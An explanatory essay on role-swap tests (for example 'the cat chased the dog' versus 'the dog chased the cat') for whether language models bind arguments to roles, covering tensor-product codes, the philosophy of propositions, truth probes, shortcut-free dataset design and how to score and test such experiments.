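# Swapping subject and object to test whether language models represent structured claims

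## What the test asks and why word order matters to a claim

A role swap exchanges the two participants in a claim and keeps the relation between them, so "the cat chased the dog" becomes "the dog chased the cat". Researchers give such pairs to language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, to find out whether a model represents who does what to whom or only which things a sentence mentions. Some compare the model's predictions for the two sentences, while others examine the numbers inside the network or alter them and observe the output. Philosophers of logic puzzled over the same contrast at the start of the twentieth century, and in the late 1980s it was central to a dispute about whether neural networks could model thought at all.

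The participants in a relation are called its arguments. If A and B are the arguments and R is the relation, a role swap turns "A R B" into "B R A". In "the cat chased the dog", the cat is the agent, the participant that acts, and the dog is the patient, the participant acted on. These roles depend on the event rather than the grammar, so the dog is still the patient in "the dog was chased by the cat", even though it is the subject.

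"The cat chased the dog" and "The dog chased the cat" have the same bag of constituents, {cat, chased, dog}, which records the arguments and relation but not their order or roles. To tell the two claims apart, a model also needs binding, a record of which filler (the cat, the dog) occupies which role (agent, patient). Without binding, a model could still tell that a passage is about pets, and it would often guess the roles correctly because dogs chase cats more often than cats chase dogs. It would fail where the meaning depends on the arrangement and plausibility doesn't help. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give examples from several domains: 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P", and Lewis Carroll's pair "I breathe when I sleep" and "I sleep when I breathe".

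### Where a model can keep the record

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises that vector through a series of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The model predicts the next token using only the last token's vector at the last layer, so everything relevant to the prediction has to reach that vector.

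In most language models, information never travels from a later token to an earlier one. The hidden state for "cat" in "the cat chased the dog" therefore cannot reflect the dog or the chasing, and the sentence could still continue "was chased by the dog", with the cat as patient. No state before the final noun can record which noun fills each role, so an experimenter who tests only earlier states will miss this information even if the model records it later. At the final noun, the states for this sentence and "the dog chased the cat" would differ even if the model recorded no roles, because one token is "dog" and the other is "cat". A later token that both sentences share, such as the full stop, gives a fairer comparison.

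Researchers usually use a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. They fit the weights on labelled examples. If the labels are "true" and "false", the classifier is a truth probe. It receives only the hidden state, not the sentence, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

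### Adding vectors and multiplying them

Much research on hidden states assumes that each concept has its own vector and that a state is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. McCoy and colleagues describe this as one framing of the Linear Representation Hypothesis, and they point out what it implies for a swap. The code for "A R B" is e(A) + e(R) + e(B), where e(A) is the vector for A, and addition ignores order. Take some invented vectors with two components each: e(cat) = (2, 1), e(chased) = (0, 3), e(dog) = (1, −1). Then

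- "the cat chased the dog" has the code (2, 1) + (0, 3) + (1, −1) = (3, 3);
- "the dog chased the cat" has the code (1, −1) + (0, 3) + (2, 1) = (3, 3).

Using vectors with thousands of components would not help. The two codes would still be identical, so no probe or later layer of the network could distinguish them.

Adding vectors for the roles does not fix the code. If e(agent) = (4, 0) and e(patient) = (0, 5), the two totals are still equal, at (7, 8). The sum contains both arguments and both roles but does not link the cat to the agent role. This is the binding problem, which cognitive scientists have mostly posed about the brain.

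Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed multiplying where the failed repair adds. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. Their tensor product, written f ⊗ r, is the table of all products of a component of f with a component of r. The code for the whole structure is the sum of these tables, Σ f ⊗ r, with one term for each binding. Keep the three vectors above as fillers and let the role vectors be (1, 0, 0) for the agent, (0, 1, 0) for the relation and (0, 0, 1) for the patient. The sums come out as follows, with each pair of numbers forming one column of the table:

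| Sentence | agent column | relation column | patient column |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the cat chased the dog" | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | (1, −1) |
| "the dog chased the cat" | (1, −1) | (0, 3) | (2, 1) |

The codes now differ. But with such simple role vectors, the tensor product amounts to three separate slots, which Smolensky thought were unnatural for a neural network. He wanted roles, like fillers, to be spread over many units. Suppose, then, that the agent role is (1, 1) and the patient role is (1, −1), and leave out the relation, which adds the same amount to both sentences. The sum for "the cat chased the dog" has the columns (3, 0) and (1, 2), while the sum for the swapped sentence has the columns (3, 0) and (−1, −2). The first column is cat plus dog, the bag-of-words sum, so it stays the same. The second is cat minus dog, so its sign flips when the nouns are swapped.

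The two codes differ by (f_cat − f_dog) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient). This difference is zero only if the cat and the dog share a vector or the agent and patient roles share one. If all the roles share one vector, the tensor product keeps no more information than the additive code.

A network can also recover the fillers, by an operation called unbinding. In the last example, half the sum of the two columns gives the agent. Columns (3, 0) and (1, 2) give (2, 1), the cat, and columns (3, 0) and (−1, −2) give (1, −1), the dog. Unbinding is exact when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The total is still the same whatever order the terms are added in, but this does no harm here because each term already includes its role. The drawback is the size of the table, which has as many entries as the number of filler components times the number of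 role components.

Such a pattern is unlikely to be visible by eye in a real hidden state. McCoy and colleagues therefore use the form W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b, where the matrix W and the vector b stretch, rotate and shift the table into an ordinary-looking vector. They report that codes of this form closely approximate hidden states in several large language models.

### Russell's problem and the argument from systematicity

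The failed repair has a precedent in logic. In *The Principles of Mathematics*, Russell (1903) analyzed the proposition "A differs from B". A proposition is what a sentence claims, and it is true or false. He broke this one into A, difference and B, but found that listing the three parts does not restore the proposition. He then added the missing relations: A is the referent, the term from which the relation proceeds, and B is the relatum, the term to which it proceeds. But "A, referent, difference, relatum, B" was still a list. Adding e(agent) and e(patient) to a sum of vectors fails for the same reason. Russell thought that the verb unifies the proposition when it actually relates its terms, but he admitted that he could not clearly explain how such a verb differs from the same verb as an item on a list.

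A later passage of *The Principles of Mathematics* contains the role swap. The parts A, greater than, and B can form three different wholes: a mere collection, the proposition that A is greater than B, and the proposition that B is greater than A. Naming the parts is enough to specify the collection, but not either proposition. In *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter from 1912, Russell tied the arrangement to truth. Othello's judgement that Desdemona loves Cassio has the same constituents as his judgement that Cassio loves Desdemona, but judging has a direction, which puts them in a different order. Each judgement is true if the relation unites the two people in the order judged. Nothing determined by the constituents alone can therefore reliably indicate truth when the roles are swapped.

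The tensor product gives each arrangement its own code and provides a procedure for reading off the fillers, but it does not explain what makes the table of numbers a claim rather than a question or a supposition with the same content.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used the swap to argue against connectionism, the programme of modelling thought with networks of simple interconnected units. Their premise was that understanding is systematic. Native speakers of English who can say that John loves the girl also know how to say that the girl loves John. Somebody who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might know only one of the two, since one can memorise any part of a phrase book without the rest. If sentences consist of parts, and "John" and "the girl" are parts of the same type, then anyone who has mastered the pattern can form both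 sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic too, so the mental representations behind the two thoughts must also consist of the same parts in different arrangements. In their view, connectionist networks had no such parts, only activations that cause other activations, unless somebody used a network merely to build a conventional symbol-processing machine.

They anticipated one solution, giving the network indivisible features such as John-as-subject and Mary-as-object. These distinguish a sentence from its role-swapped version, because Mary-as-subject and Mary-as-object are different features. But those two features are no more related than any other two, so the systematicity remains unexplained. The features also can't distinguish some sentences with two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" yield exactly the same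 set. Richer features, such as being the one who loves Mary, would separate them, but the number of primitive features would then approach the number of sentences in the language. McCoy and colleagues doubt indivisible features on similar grounds, since a model would have to learn a separate vector for every combination of word and position.

Smolensky began his work on the tensor product in response to this attack. A tensor code builds cat-as-agent and cat-as-patient from the same cat vector, so the two are connected in a way that indivisible features are not. A tensor code with only one agent role and one patient role also fails on the two-clause sentence, but Smolensky allowed the product to be used recursively, so that a role can itself be a product, such as agent combined with first clause.

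Whether this reply answers Fodor and Pylyshyn depends on what counts as a part. They required the representation of a complex thought to literally contain the representations of its constituents, and required those constituents to cause what the system does next. The cat's vector sits in its own column in the version with slots, but in the version with overlapping roles each column mixes the cat with the dog, and the cat can only be recovered by a calculation. The reply shows that a network can be systematic, but it seems to me weaker at explaining why thinkers always are, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know.

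### Structured propositions and sets of possible worlds

A swap test cannot decide between two rival philosophical views of what a proposition is, because both distinguish the swapped claims. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) sets out one standard view, on which propositions are structured entities composed of concepts. The arrangement of the concepts is part of the content, and a role swap changes it. On the rival view, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defended, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which the claim is true. This set has no parts that stand for the cat or the dog, but the swapped claims still correspond to different sets, because in some possible worlds the cat chased the dog and the dog never chased the cat. If the relation is asymmetric, meaning that it cannot hold in both directions, as with "is larger than", the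 two sets have no world in common.

The two views give different results for other pairs. "A differs from B" and "B differs from A" are true in the same worlds, so they express one proposition on Stalnaker's view, whereas Russell counted two. The same goes for sentences that use a relation and its converse, such as "A is larger than B" and "B is smaller than A", which pick out the same worlds with different concepts. Even finding that a model treats converses exactly alike would not settle the question because, as Fodor and Pylyshyn point out in a footnote, the structure of a representation does not follow from the structure of its content. A network could use a tensor code to represent a set of worlds, or an indivisible code to represent a structured proposition.

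### Why truth probes raise the question

Chalmers argues that researchers who want to understand an AI system need to know its propositional attitudes, such as what it believes and what it aims at, and not just which concepts are active in it. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A longer list of concepts would help here, since only one of the two contains a negation. But "the guard attacked the prisoner" and "the prisoner attacked the guard" contain the same concepts, so even a complete list would not distinguish them. Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging, a running record of a system's relevant attitudes, and a log of active concepts would have the same entry for both attacks. Recording which concept is bound to which role would still leave the log incomplete, because a system can represent an attack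 as something that happened or as something to bring about.

A truth probe seems to measure a model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a model if it internally tags sentences as true or false and uses those tags to work out what to output. They warn that even if the hidden states for true and false claims separate neatly along one direction, that direction might capture some property other than truth. Swapped pairs help to check this because both sentences have the same words and topic, so a probe that responds only to those must score them alike. A probe that labels both "Jupiter is larger than Mars" and "Mars is larger than Jupiter" as true is not tracking the truth of either claim.

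Herrmann and Levinstein name four conditions that a belief-like representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Labeling both sentences about the two planets true violates accuracy and coherence, in the ordinary sense of those words, because one sentence is false and the two cannot both be true. Labeling both sentences correctly would still not test use, because a probe can pick up information the model never uses.

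### Five findings of increasing strength

Experiments with swapped arguments can therefore support different conclusions. The five below run roughly from weak to strong, based on which alternative explanations each rules out. The order is not strict, because an experimenter might show that a model uses roles when it answers questions and still find that its truth judgements do not depend on them.

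1. Sensitivity to order. The model's output or hidden state changes when the arguments trade places. This excludes a pure bag of constituents. A code that records only which noun came first would pass.

2. Sensitivity to role across different wordings. The model treats "the cat chased the dog" and "the dog was chased by the cat" alike, and treats "the dog chased the cat" differently. Word position no longer suffices, because the cat comes first in one of the matching sentences and last in the other.

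3. Sensitivity of truth judgements to role. The verdict of the model, or of a truth probe, turns from true to false when the arguments of an asymmetric relation trade places. A model might still manage this by having stored each familiar sentence separately, like an entry in the phrase book.

4. Recombination of roles with new fillers. McCoy and colleagues, for instance, fit their tensor code to sentences in which "scientist" never occurs as the subject and then apply it to sentences in which it does. Success tells against indivisible features such as scientist-as-subject, for which the fitting sentences provide no vector.

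5. Causal use. The experimenter changes the binding inside the hidden state, leaves the input alone, and the output changes to match. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", McCoy and colleagues move "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's, and the model then behaves as if the lawyer had been the clever one. A probe's success cannot establish this, since the information it reads may play no part in what the model does.

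## Building swapped sentences that shortcuts cannot solve

Researchers can draw these conclusions only if the sentences leave no easier way to get the right answer. A model with no record of who chewed what can still reject "the bone chewed the dog", because bones don't chew. Researchers rule out such shortcuts as they choose, in order, a relation, arguments for it, the set of wordings in which each pair of arguments appears, and a way to score the results.

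### Choosing the relation

What a swap does to the truth of a claim depends on the relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) classifies relations by what follows for "B R A" when "A R B" is true:

| Type of relation | Example | If "A R B" is true, "B R A" is |
|---|---|---|
| symmetric | "is married to" | true |
| asymmetric | "is taller than" | false |
| neither | "loves", "chased" | true in some cases, false in others |

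The names vary between authors. The encyclopedia calls every relation that isn't symmetric "non-symmetric", so "is taller than" and "loves" both count. According to a footnote in *Non-symmetric Relations*, Russell used "not-symmetric" only for relations such as "loves", which are neither symmetric nor asymmetric. *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2025) uses "antisymmetric" for what the table calls asymmetric. Mathematicians use "antisymmetric" for a weaker condition, which the relation "is at most as large as" between numbers also meets.

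Asymmetric relations suit a truth test best, because swapping the subject and object of a true claim always makes it false. A false claim can stay false when swapped, however. If A and B are unrelated, "A is a parent of B" and "B is a parent of A" are both false. To get one true sentence and one false one, an experimenter who uses "is a parent of" has to start from a real parent and child, whereas any two things of unequal size work for "is larger than".

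Symmetric relations make good controls. "France borders Spain" stays true after the swap, so it can reveal a probe that changes its output whenever two names are swapped. With "loves" or "chased", the swap alone doesn't determine whether the new sentence is true, so the experimenter has to supply the event, for example by giving the model "the cat chased the dog" and asking who did the chasing. A bare "is" also needs care, since "B is A" is not always a valid reversal of "A is B".

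Mixing symmetric and asymmetric relations in one dataset does not by itself force a model to attend to the subject and object. Yuan and Vlachos gave models a sentence and its swapped version and asked whether the first entailed or contradicted the second. Their 400,000 examples covered 14 relations from Wikidata, an open database of facts. Guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa-Large, an older and fairly small language model, scored 48.3%, and a version already trained on general inference problems scored 51.2%. After retraining on only 48 examples, the model scored 100%, even when database codes such as Q7024230 replaced the names.

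Yuan and Vlachos expected the perfect score, because the right answer does not depend on which entities the sentence mentions. It also does not depend on their order, because the second sentence is always a swap. The answer is therefore always contradiction for "is part of" and entailment for "borders", so a classifier that used only the relation would score 100%. Adding items whose second sentence paraphrases the first without a swap would fix this, because "is part of" would then appear with both answers.

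### Choosing the arguments

In *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2023) used only asymmetric relations whose claims would still make sense with the subject and object swapped. This ruled out "native language", which links a person to a language. A language cannot have a native language, so a model could get the answer from the types alone. The researchers selected 17 relations by hand from existing collections of facts, sampled 80 examples of each and discarded the unsuitable ones, which left 1,240.

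"France is in Paris" fails the same requirement. A model can reject it because cities do not contain countries, without knowing anything else about Paris or France. "Marseille is north of Lyon" is also false, but Marseille and Lyon are both cities, so a model can't reject it from their types alone.

The type shortcut still requires some information about word order, since "the teacher bought the laptop" and "the laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words. It is a shortcut because the model needs only one argument. It can reject "the laptop bought" without relating the laptop to the teacher. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) calls this an animacy violation, where an inanimate thing occupies a role that only an animate one can fill.

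Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, measured how much such violations help. They compared the probabilities that five models released between 2018 and 2023 gave to the two versions of each swapped pair. On 128 pairs with a person and a thing, such as the teacher and the laptop, the models favoured the sensible version 93 to 98% of the time. On 129 pairs with two animate participants, such as "the nanny tutored the boy" and "the boy tutored the nanny", they favoured the expected version 74 to 84% of the time. Human ratings were higher for the expected version in 100% and 95% of the pairs, respectively. The 100% is partly a result of the design, because the researchers dropped raters who did not separate the two versions of the person-and-thing pairs by at least one point on average.

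A much simpler system, which scores how well each noun fits the verb's typical participants, reached 90% on the pairs with a person and a thing but did no better than chance on the animate pairs. A study that used only pairs with a person and a thing could have concluded that the system represents roles well. Animacy does not explain the whole gap, because the human ratings suggest that the animate pairs were also harder for other reasons. The ratings of the two versions differed by an average of 0.38 for the animate pairs, compared with 0.78 for the others, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

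Even when two arguments are of the same type, one may be more likely to be the agent. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took the subject, verb and object from naturally occurring sentences, removed the grammatical endings, shuffled the nouns and asked people which noun was the agent. English speakers chose correctly about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%. A neural network had a median accuracy of 87% on a similar task in 30 languages. By this estimate, readers need grammatical cues such as word order to find the agent in at most 10 to 15% of such clauses. A model with broad knowledge of the world could therefore get almost nine in ten items right on a test drawn from ordinary text without using word order.

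Sentences written for an experiment are also often more plausible in one order than the other. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) lists ten agent–patient reversals, among them "The doctor examined the patient" and "The lion hunted the zebra", whose swapped versions describe much rarer events. The list was a control in a study of ambiguous words. If it were used to test roles, a model could do well just by knowing which event is more common.

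The usual remedy is to have people rate how plausible each sentence is and keep the pairs whose two versions get similar ratings. Kauf and colleagues had at least 18 people rate each sentence in their main set on a scale from 1 to 7. The set included 134 pairs that were plausible both ways, such as "the cheerleader kissed the quarterback" and its swap. The models appropriately gave the two versions comparable scores. Balanced pairs suit a test that asks who kissed whom, but neither version is correct until the experimenter adds a question or a context, so sentence probabilities alone cannot show that a model knows the roles.

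In a truth test, one version of each pair has to be true, and a model has probably read true claims about famous things more often than false ones. An experimenter can avoid this imbalance by using facts that people rarely write down, such as "seventy-three is larger than fifty-eight." *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses number words like these in its comparison sentences. If the facts are familiar, the experimenter can include equal numbers of pairs in which the true version sounds likely and pairs in which it sounds unlikely.

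Several smaller leaks remain.

- Word frequency. A swap keeps the words, so the overall frequency of the nouns is the same in both versions. Their order can still give a clue, because people tend to write more about large countries than small ones, and "the familiar name comes first" can then stand in for "the larger one comes first". Pairs such as Kazakhstan and France help, since Kazakhstan covers much more land and English texts mention it less. Kauf and colleagues dealt with frequency afterwards instead, by estimating it from Google's collection of digitised books and including it in their statistical analysis.

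- Token count. If one noun takes three tokens and the other takes one, the verb sits at different positions in the two versions, and a comparison of hidden states at a fixed position mixes up roles and lengths. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) describes replacing such nouns with single-token ones, for example "gnome" with "bear", under the same plausibility constraints as the original sentences.

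- Grammar. Swapping the nouns in "the dog chases the cats" gives "the cats chases the dog", which a model can reject for its verb ending. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) describes a procedure for natural sentences that swaps a subject and object only if they are both singular or both plural, neither is a pronoun and neither belongs to a compound. Pronouns cause trouble because "she saw him" turns into "him saw she".

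- Position. Each argument should come first as often as it comes second, and should be the larger one in about half of its pairs. Otherwise "Jupiter comes first" is enough to predict that "is larger than" holds. The largest item in any collection breaks this rule, so its pairs deserve a separate check.

Splitting a swapped pair between the training and test sets can make a probe's score misleadingly low or high. Suppose a probe trains on "seventy-three is larger than fifty-eight" and memorises that sentences about these two numbers are true. It will then get "fifty-eight is larger than seventy-three" wrong, and across many such pairs it will score below 50%. If the test sentence is instead "fifty-eight is smaller than seventy-three", the probe will get it right without comparing the numbers.

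Kauf and colleagues therefore kept both versions of a sentence on the same side of the split. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, held out all sentences about each pair of entities in turn and trained on the rest. If an entity appears in more than one pair, a probe can still learn that it is usually the larger one or the agent. Holding out individual entities prevents this, and Dawlah and colleagues did so when they fitted the directions they used to alter the model's hidden states.

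### Four sentences and three proofs

Even with well-chosen arguments, a single relation leaves one large gap. To close it, take two things, A and B, with A the larger, and write the comparison in every combination of order and relation:

| Sentence | Truth |
|---|---|
| "A is larger than B" | true |
| "B is larger than A" | false |
| "A is smaller than B" | false |
| "B is smaller than A" | true |

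"Is smaller than" is the converse of "is larger than", so the two true sentences state the same fact. A and B each come first in one true sentence and one false sentence, and each relation appears in one true sentence and one false sentence. So neither the order nor the relation predicts truth on its own, but together they determine it.

A linear probe gives a hidden state h the score w · h + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, and labels the sentence "true" if the score is above zero. How many of the four sentences the probe can label correctly depends on how the hidden state encodes them.

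On the purely additive code, "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than A" share one hidden state, so any probe gives them the same score and the same label. That label is right for one sentence and wrong for the other. The same is true of the pair with "smaller", so any probe's accuracy on a collection of such pairs is exactly 50%. In *Is Structure Necessary for Modeling Argument Expectations in Distributional Semantics?* (2017), models that ignored structure gave the normal and reversed versions of "customer, waitress, serve" exactly the same score, so the paper gives results on such items only for a model that used structure.

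Now suppose that each argument has two vectors, one for coming first and one for coming second, and that the hidden state is still a sum. The probe's score for "X R Y" then splits into separate contributions:

score(X R Y) = u(X) + v(Y) + c(R)

Here u(X) is what X contributes as the first argument, v(Y) is what Y contributes as the second, and c(R) is what the relation contributes, including the constant b. If weighted sums can recover the sizes of both arguments separately, some weights make u(X) equal to X's size, v(Y) equal to the negative of Y's size, and c(larger) equal to zero. The score is then X's size minus Y's size, which is positive exactly when "X is larger than Y" is true.

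Suppose A has size 7 and B has size 3. "A is larger than B" scores 7 − 3 = 4, and "B is larger than A" scores 3 − 7 = −4. The same weights work for every pair of unequal things, including pairs the probe has never seen. So a linear probe can reach 100% accuracy on swapped sentences with "larger" even though the word "larger" contributes nothing to the score. The result rules out a bag of constituents, but it does not show that the hidden state combines the relation with its arguments. The assumption about size is plausible because Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-13B represents the size of numbers linearly.

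Adding "smaller" defeats this probe. Subtract the score of "B is larger than A" from the score of "A is larger than B". The relation's contribution cancels, which leaves

D = u(A) + v(B) − u(B) − v(A).

Subtracting the score of "B is smaller than A" from that of "A is smaller than B" gives the same D. To rank the "larger" pair correctly, the probe must score "A is larger than B" higher, so D must be positive. To rank the "smaller" pair correctly, it must score "A is smaller than B" lower, so D must be negative. A linear probe on this code can therefore rank at most one of the two pairs correctly, whatever its weights. If D is zero, both pairs are ties.

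The probe cannot label all four sentences correctly either. The two true sentences have the same total score as the two false ones, because each total is the sum of u(A), u(B), v(A), v(B), c(larger) and c(smaller). Labeling all four correctly would require positive scores for both true sentences and scores of zero or less for both false ones, which would make the true sentences' total higher.

The probe can still get three out of four right, though. In the illustration, let c(smaller) be 6. "A is smaller than B" now scores 4 + 6 = 10, and "B is smaller than A" scores −4 + 6 = 2. The probe labels both as true, so it gets one of them right, along with both sentences with "larger". If c(smaller) exceeds every difference in size in the dataset, the probe gets three right in every set of four, for an overall accuracy of 75%. That would look well above chance, even though the probe compares sizes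 only for "larger" and labels every sentence with "smaller" true.

### What the probe can add, and what a failure means

Multiplying two numbers, one for the order and one for the relation, separates the true sentences from the false ones. The order counts as +1 if the larger thing comes first and −1 if it comes second, and the relation counts as +1 for "larger" and −1 for "smaller". The product is +1 for both true sentences and −1 for both false ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the order depends on the relation. A linear probe can add the two numbers but cannot multiply them, so if it labels all four sentences correctly for argument pairs outside its training data, the network has already done something equivalent to the multiplication.

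A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself. A quadratic probe, for example, weights products of two components of the hidden state as well as single components. If the state contains the order and the relation separately, such a probe can combine them and label all four sentences correctly, even if the model never combined them. Its success therefore shows only that the state contains both pieces of information.

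Nonlinear probes are still useful for checking a negative result. Dawlah and colleagues tried a quadratic probe alongside their linear one so that a failure to find roles could not be due to a weak probe. A positive result is still better evidence when it comes from a linear probe.

A linear probe can fail on the four sentences even when the model represents which name fills which role. Smolensky's tensor product code binds every filler to its role, but it is a position-marked sum, whether its roles have separate slots or overlap, so a linear probe on it gets at most three of the sentences right. A weighted sum of such a state cannot recover the result of checking the claim.

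Another useful control is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the model. Even an untrained network transforms its inputs nonlinearly and may produce some of the interaction by accident. The probe's score on the untrained copy shows how much of the original score comes from this effect.

### Separating roles from positions

Passive versions show whether a probe for agents is only reading word order. Suppose the question is whether the cat is the agent:

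| Sentence | Is the cat the agent? |
|---|---|
| "The cat chased the dog" | yes |
| "The dog chased the cat" | no |
| "The cat was chased by the dog" | no |
| "The dog was chased by the cat" | yes |

This set has the same layout as the one with "larger" and "smaller", but uses active and passive in place of the two relations. The same proof applies. If the state is a sum of nouns marked for position plus a vector for active or passive, a linear probe can answer correctly for at most three of the four sentences. Passives contain extra tokens, "was" and "by", but these appear equally often with each answer.

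Dawlah and colleagues built their materials this way. Each family has four sentences, one for each combination of a given entity's role (agent or patient) and position (first or second). The families cover several constructions besides the passive. Averaging over the two positions cancels any effect of word order.

A classifier that decides whether two sentences have the same meaning can still use the word "by" as a shortcut. If the nouns come in opposite orders and only one sentence contains "by", the meanings match. Denning, Guo and colleagues identified this shortcut in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) and wrote each event in twelve structures to block it.

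"Is larger than" has no passive, so reversing the order of its nouns without changing the meaning requires its converse, "is smaller than". Some verbs have both, such as "bought from", which has a passive and the converse "sold to".

When a model chooses between written answers, their wording can also give away the correct one. Qi and colleagues redefined the notation (x, has part, y) to mean that y has a part called x, and then asked which request matches (?, has part, hilt). The wrong option was to find something "that has a part called hilt", which repeats the notation's words but reverses the relation. The correct option was to find something "that hilt contains". A model that matched words would choose the wrong option. The same model would have been right if the correct option had repeated the notation's words and the wrong one had been the paraphrase, so a fair test varies which answer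 repeats the words of the question.

### Two scores

The ranking score is the share of swapped pairs in which the true sentence gets a higher score than the false one. Kauf and colleagues used the same measure for plausibility, comparing the probability of the whole plausible sentence with that of the implausible one. Ranking needs no threshold, so a probe gains nothing from a bias towards "true". Guessing gives 50%. Counting each tie as half a success also gives 50% to a code that cannot distinguish the two sentences, whereas counting ties as failures would give it zero.

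The agreement score is the share of claims that get the same label as their converse. For example, "A is larger than B" should get the same label as "B is smaller than A". Computing the score doesn't require knowing which claims are true, so it also works for facts that the experimenter cannot check.

The two scores detect different faults. The table shows both for four invented probes on the same four sentences, where A has size 7 and B has size 3. The sentence scores are listed in the order "A is larger than B", "B is larger than A", "A is smaller than B", "B is smaller than A".

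| Probe (invented) | Scores | Correct labels | Ranking | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive code, everything labelled true | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 of 4 | 50% (two ties) | 100% |
| Position-marked code, relation ignored | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0% |
| Position-marked code, 6 added for "smaller" | 4, −4, 10, 2 | 3 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Code that contains the interaction | 4, −4, −4, 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |

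The three faulty probes have the same ranking score, even though one of them labels three sentences correctly. Their agreement scores differ, but the probe that labels every sentence as true has perfect agreement, so agreement means little without the ranking score.

The share of "true" labels also affects how often labels agree by chance. If a probe labels a share p of sentences true regardless of their content, its labels for a claim and its converse agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% for p = 0.5 but 82% for p = 0.9, which could easily be mistaken for coherence.

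### How far luck can move a score

Suppose, as another invented example, that a model ranks 108 of 200 swapped pairs correctly, or 54%. The standard error, which measures how much such a percentage varies from one sample of pairs to another, is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 200) ≈ 0.035.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47 to 61%, which is 1.96 standard errors, or 6.9 percentage points, either side of the 54% score. A model that guessed could easily have produced this result. Under an exact binomial test, the probability that pure guessing would give a score at least this far from 100 correct is about 0.29. With 200 pairs, a model needs about 114 correct for the whole interval to lie above 50%. With a score of 54%, the experimenter would need about 600 pairs.

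Published tests are often smaller than that. On the 129 animate pairs of Kauf and colleagues, GPT-2 scored 74%, with an interval of roughly 66 to 82%, and MPT, the largest of the five models, scored 84%, with an interval of roughly 78 to 90%. Both models did clearly better than guessing, but these intervals alone do not establish that the two differ.

The calculation also assumes that the 200 pairs are independent. If the experimenter made them by putting 40 pairs of nouns into five sentence templates, they are not independent, because a model that has learned which of two things is larger will tend to be right in all five. If the five results always match, there are only 40 independent observations, and the interval around 54% widens to about 39 to 69%. Counting the two sentences of a swapped pair as separate observations makes the same mistake.

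Dawlah and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling whole families, so that sentences about the same entities enter or leave the sample together. They repeatedly draw families at random from their data, allowing repeats, recompute the result for each draw, and take the spread of the results as the uncertainty. If families share nouns, this method still understates the uncertainty, and the experimenter should resample the nouns as well.

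## Checking whether the model's predictions respect roles

A probe's failure to find roles means little if the model can't tell the two claims apart. Suppose a probe can't pick out the agent in "the cat chased the dog". If the model also gives the wrong answer when asked who did the chasing, its hidden states may contain no record of the agent, and a better probe would then fail too. If the model answers correctly for both this sentence and "the dog chased the cat", the experimenter has reason to try another layer, token or type of probe. But the model might work out the role only after reading the question, in which case the hidden states for the sentence need not contain it.

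### Surprisal at the verb

Checking predictions requires only the probabilities that the model gives to words. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability of a word w after a context c:

S(w | c) = −log₂ P(w | c)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

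In one example, the context is "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had" and the next word is "served". Swapping the nouns gives "which waitress the customer had", which makes the customer the agent, and customers rarely serve waitresses. If a model gives "served" a probability of 1/4 in the original context and 1/32 in the swapped one, the surprisals are 2 bits and 5 bits, so the swap has an effect of 3 bits. The effect would be exactly zero for a model that represented the context only as an unordered bag of constituents. It would be negative if the model gave the verb a higher probability in the swapped context. The verb's overall rarity cancels out because the verb is the same in both contexts.

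The effect depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 8 in this example. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.0005 also give 3 bits, although the gap between them is only 0.0035.

### An early result on BERT

Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, made this kind of comparison with BERT, a model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. She took 44 pairs of contexts, including the one about the waitress, from a study of brain responses by Chow and colleagues (2016). She put the blank at the end, so all the useful words came before it. The smaller version of BERT gave the verb a higher probability in the appropriate context 75% of the time, and the larger version did so 86% of the time. With 44 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 62–88% and 76–97%. Both versions did better than guessing, but the difference between them could be due to chance.

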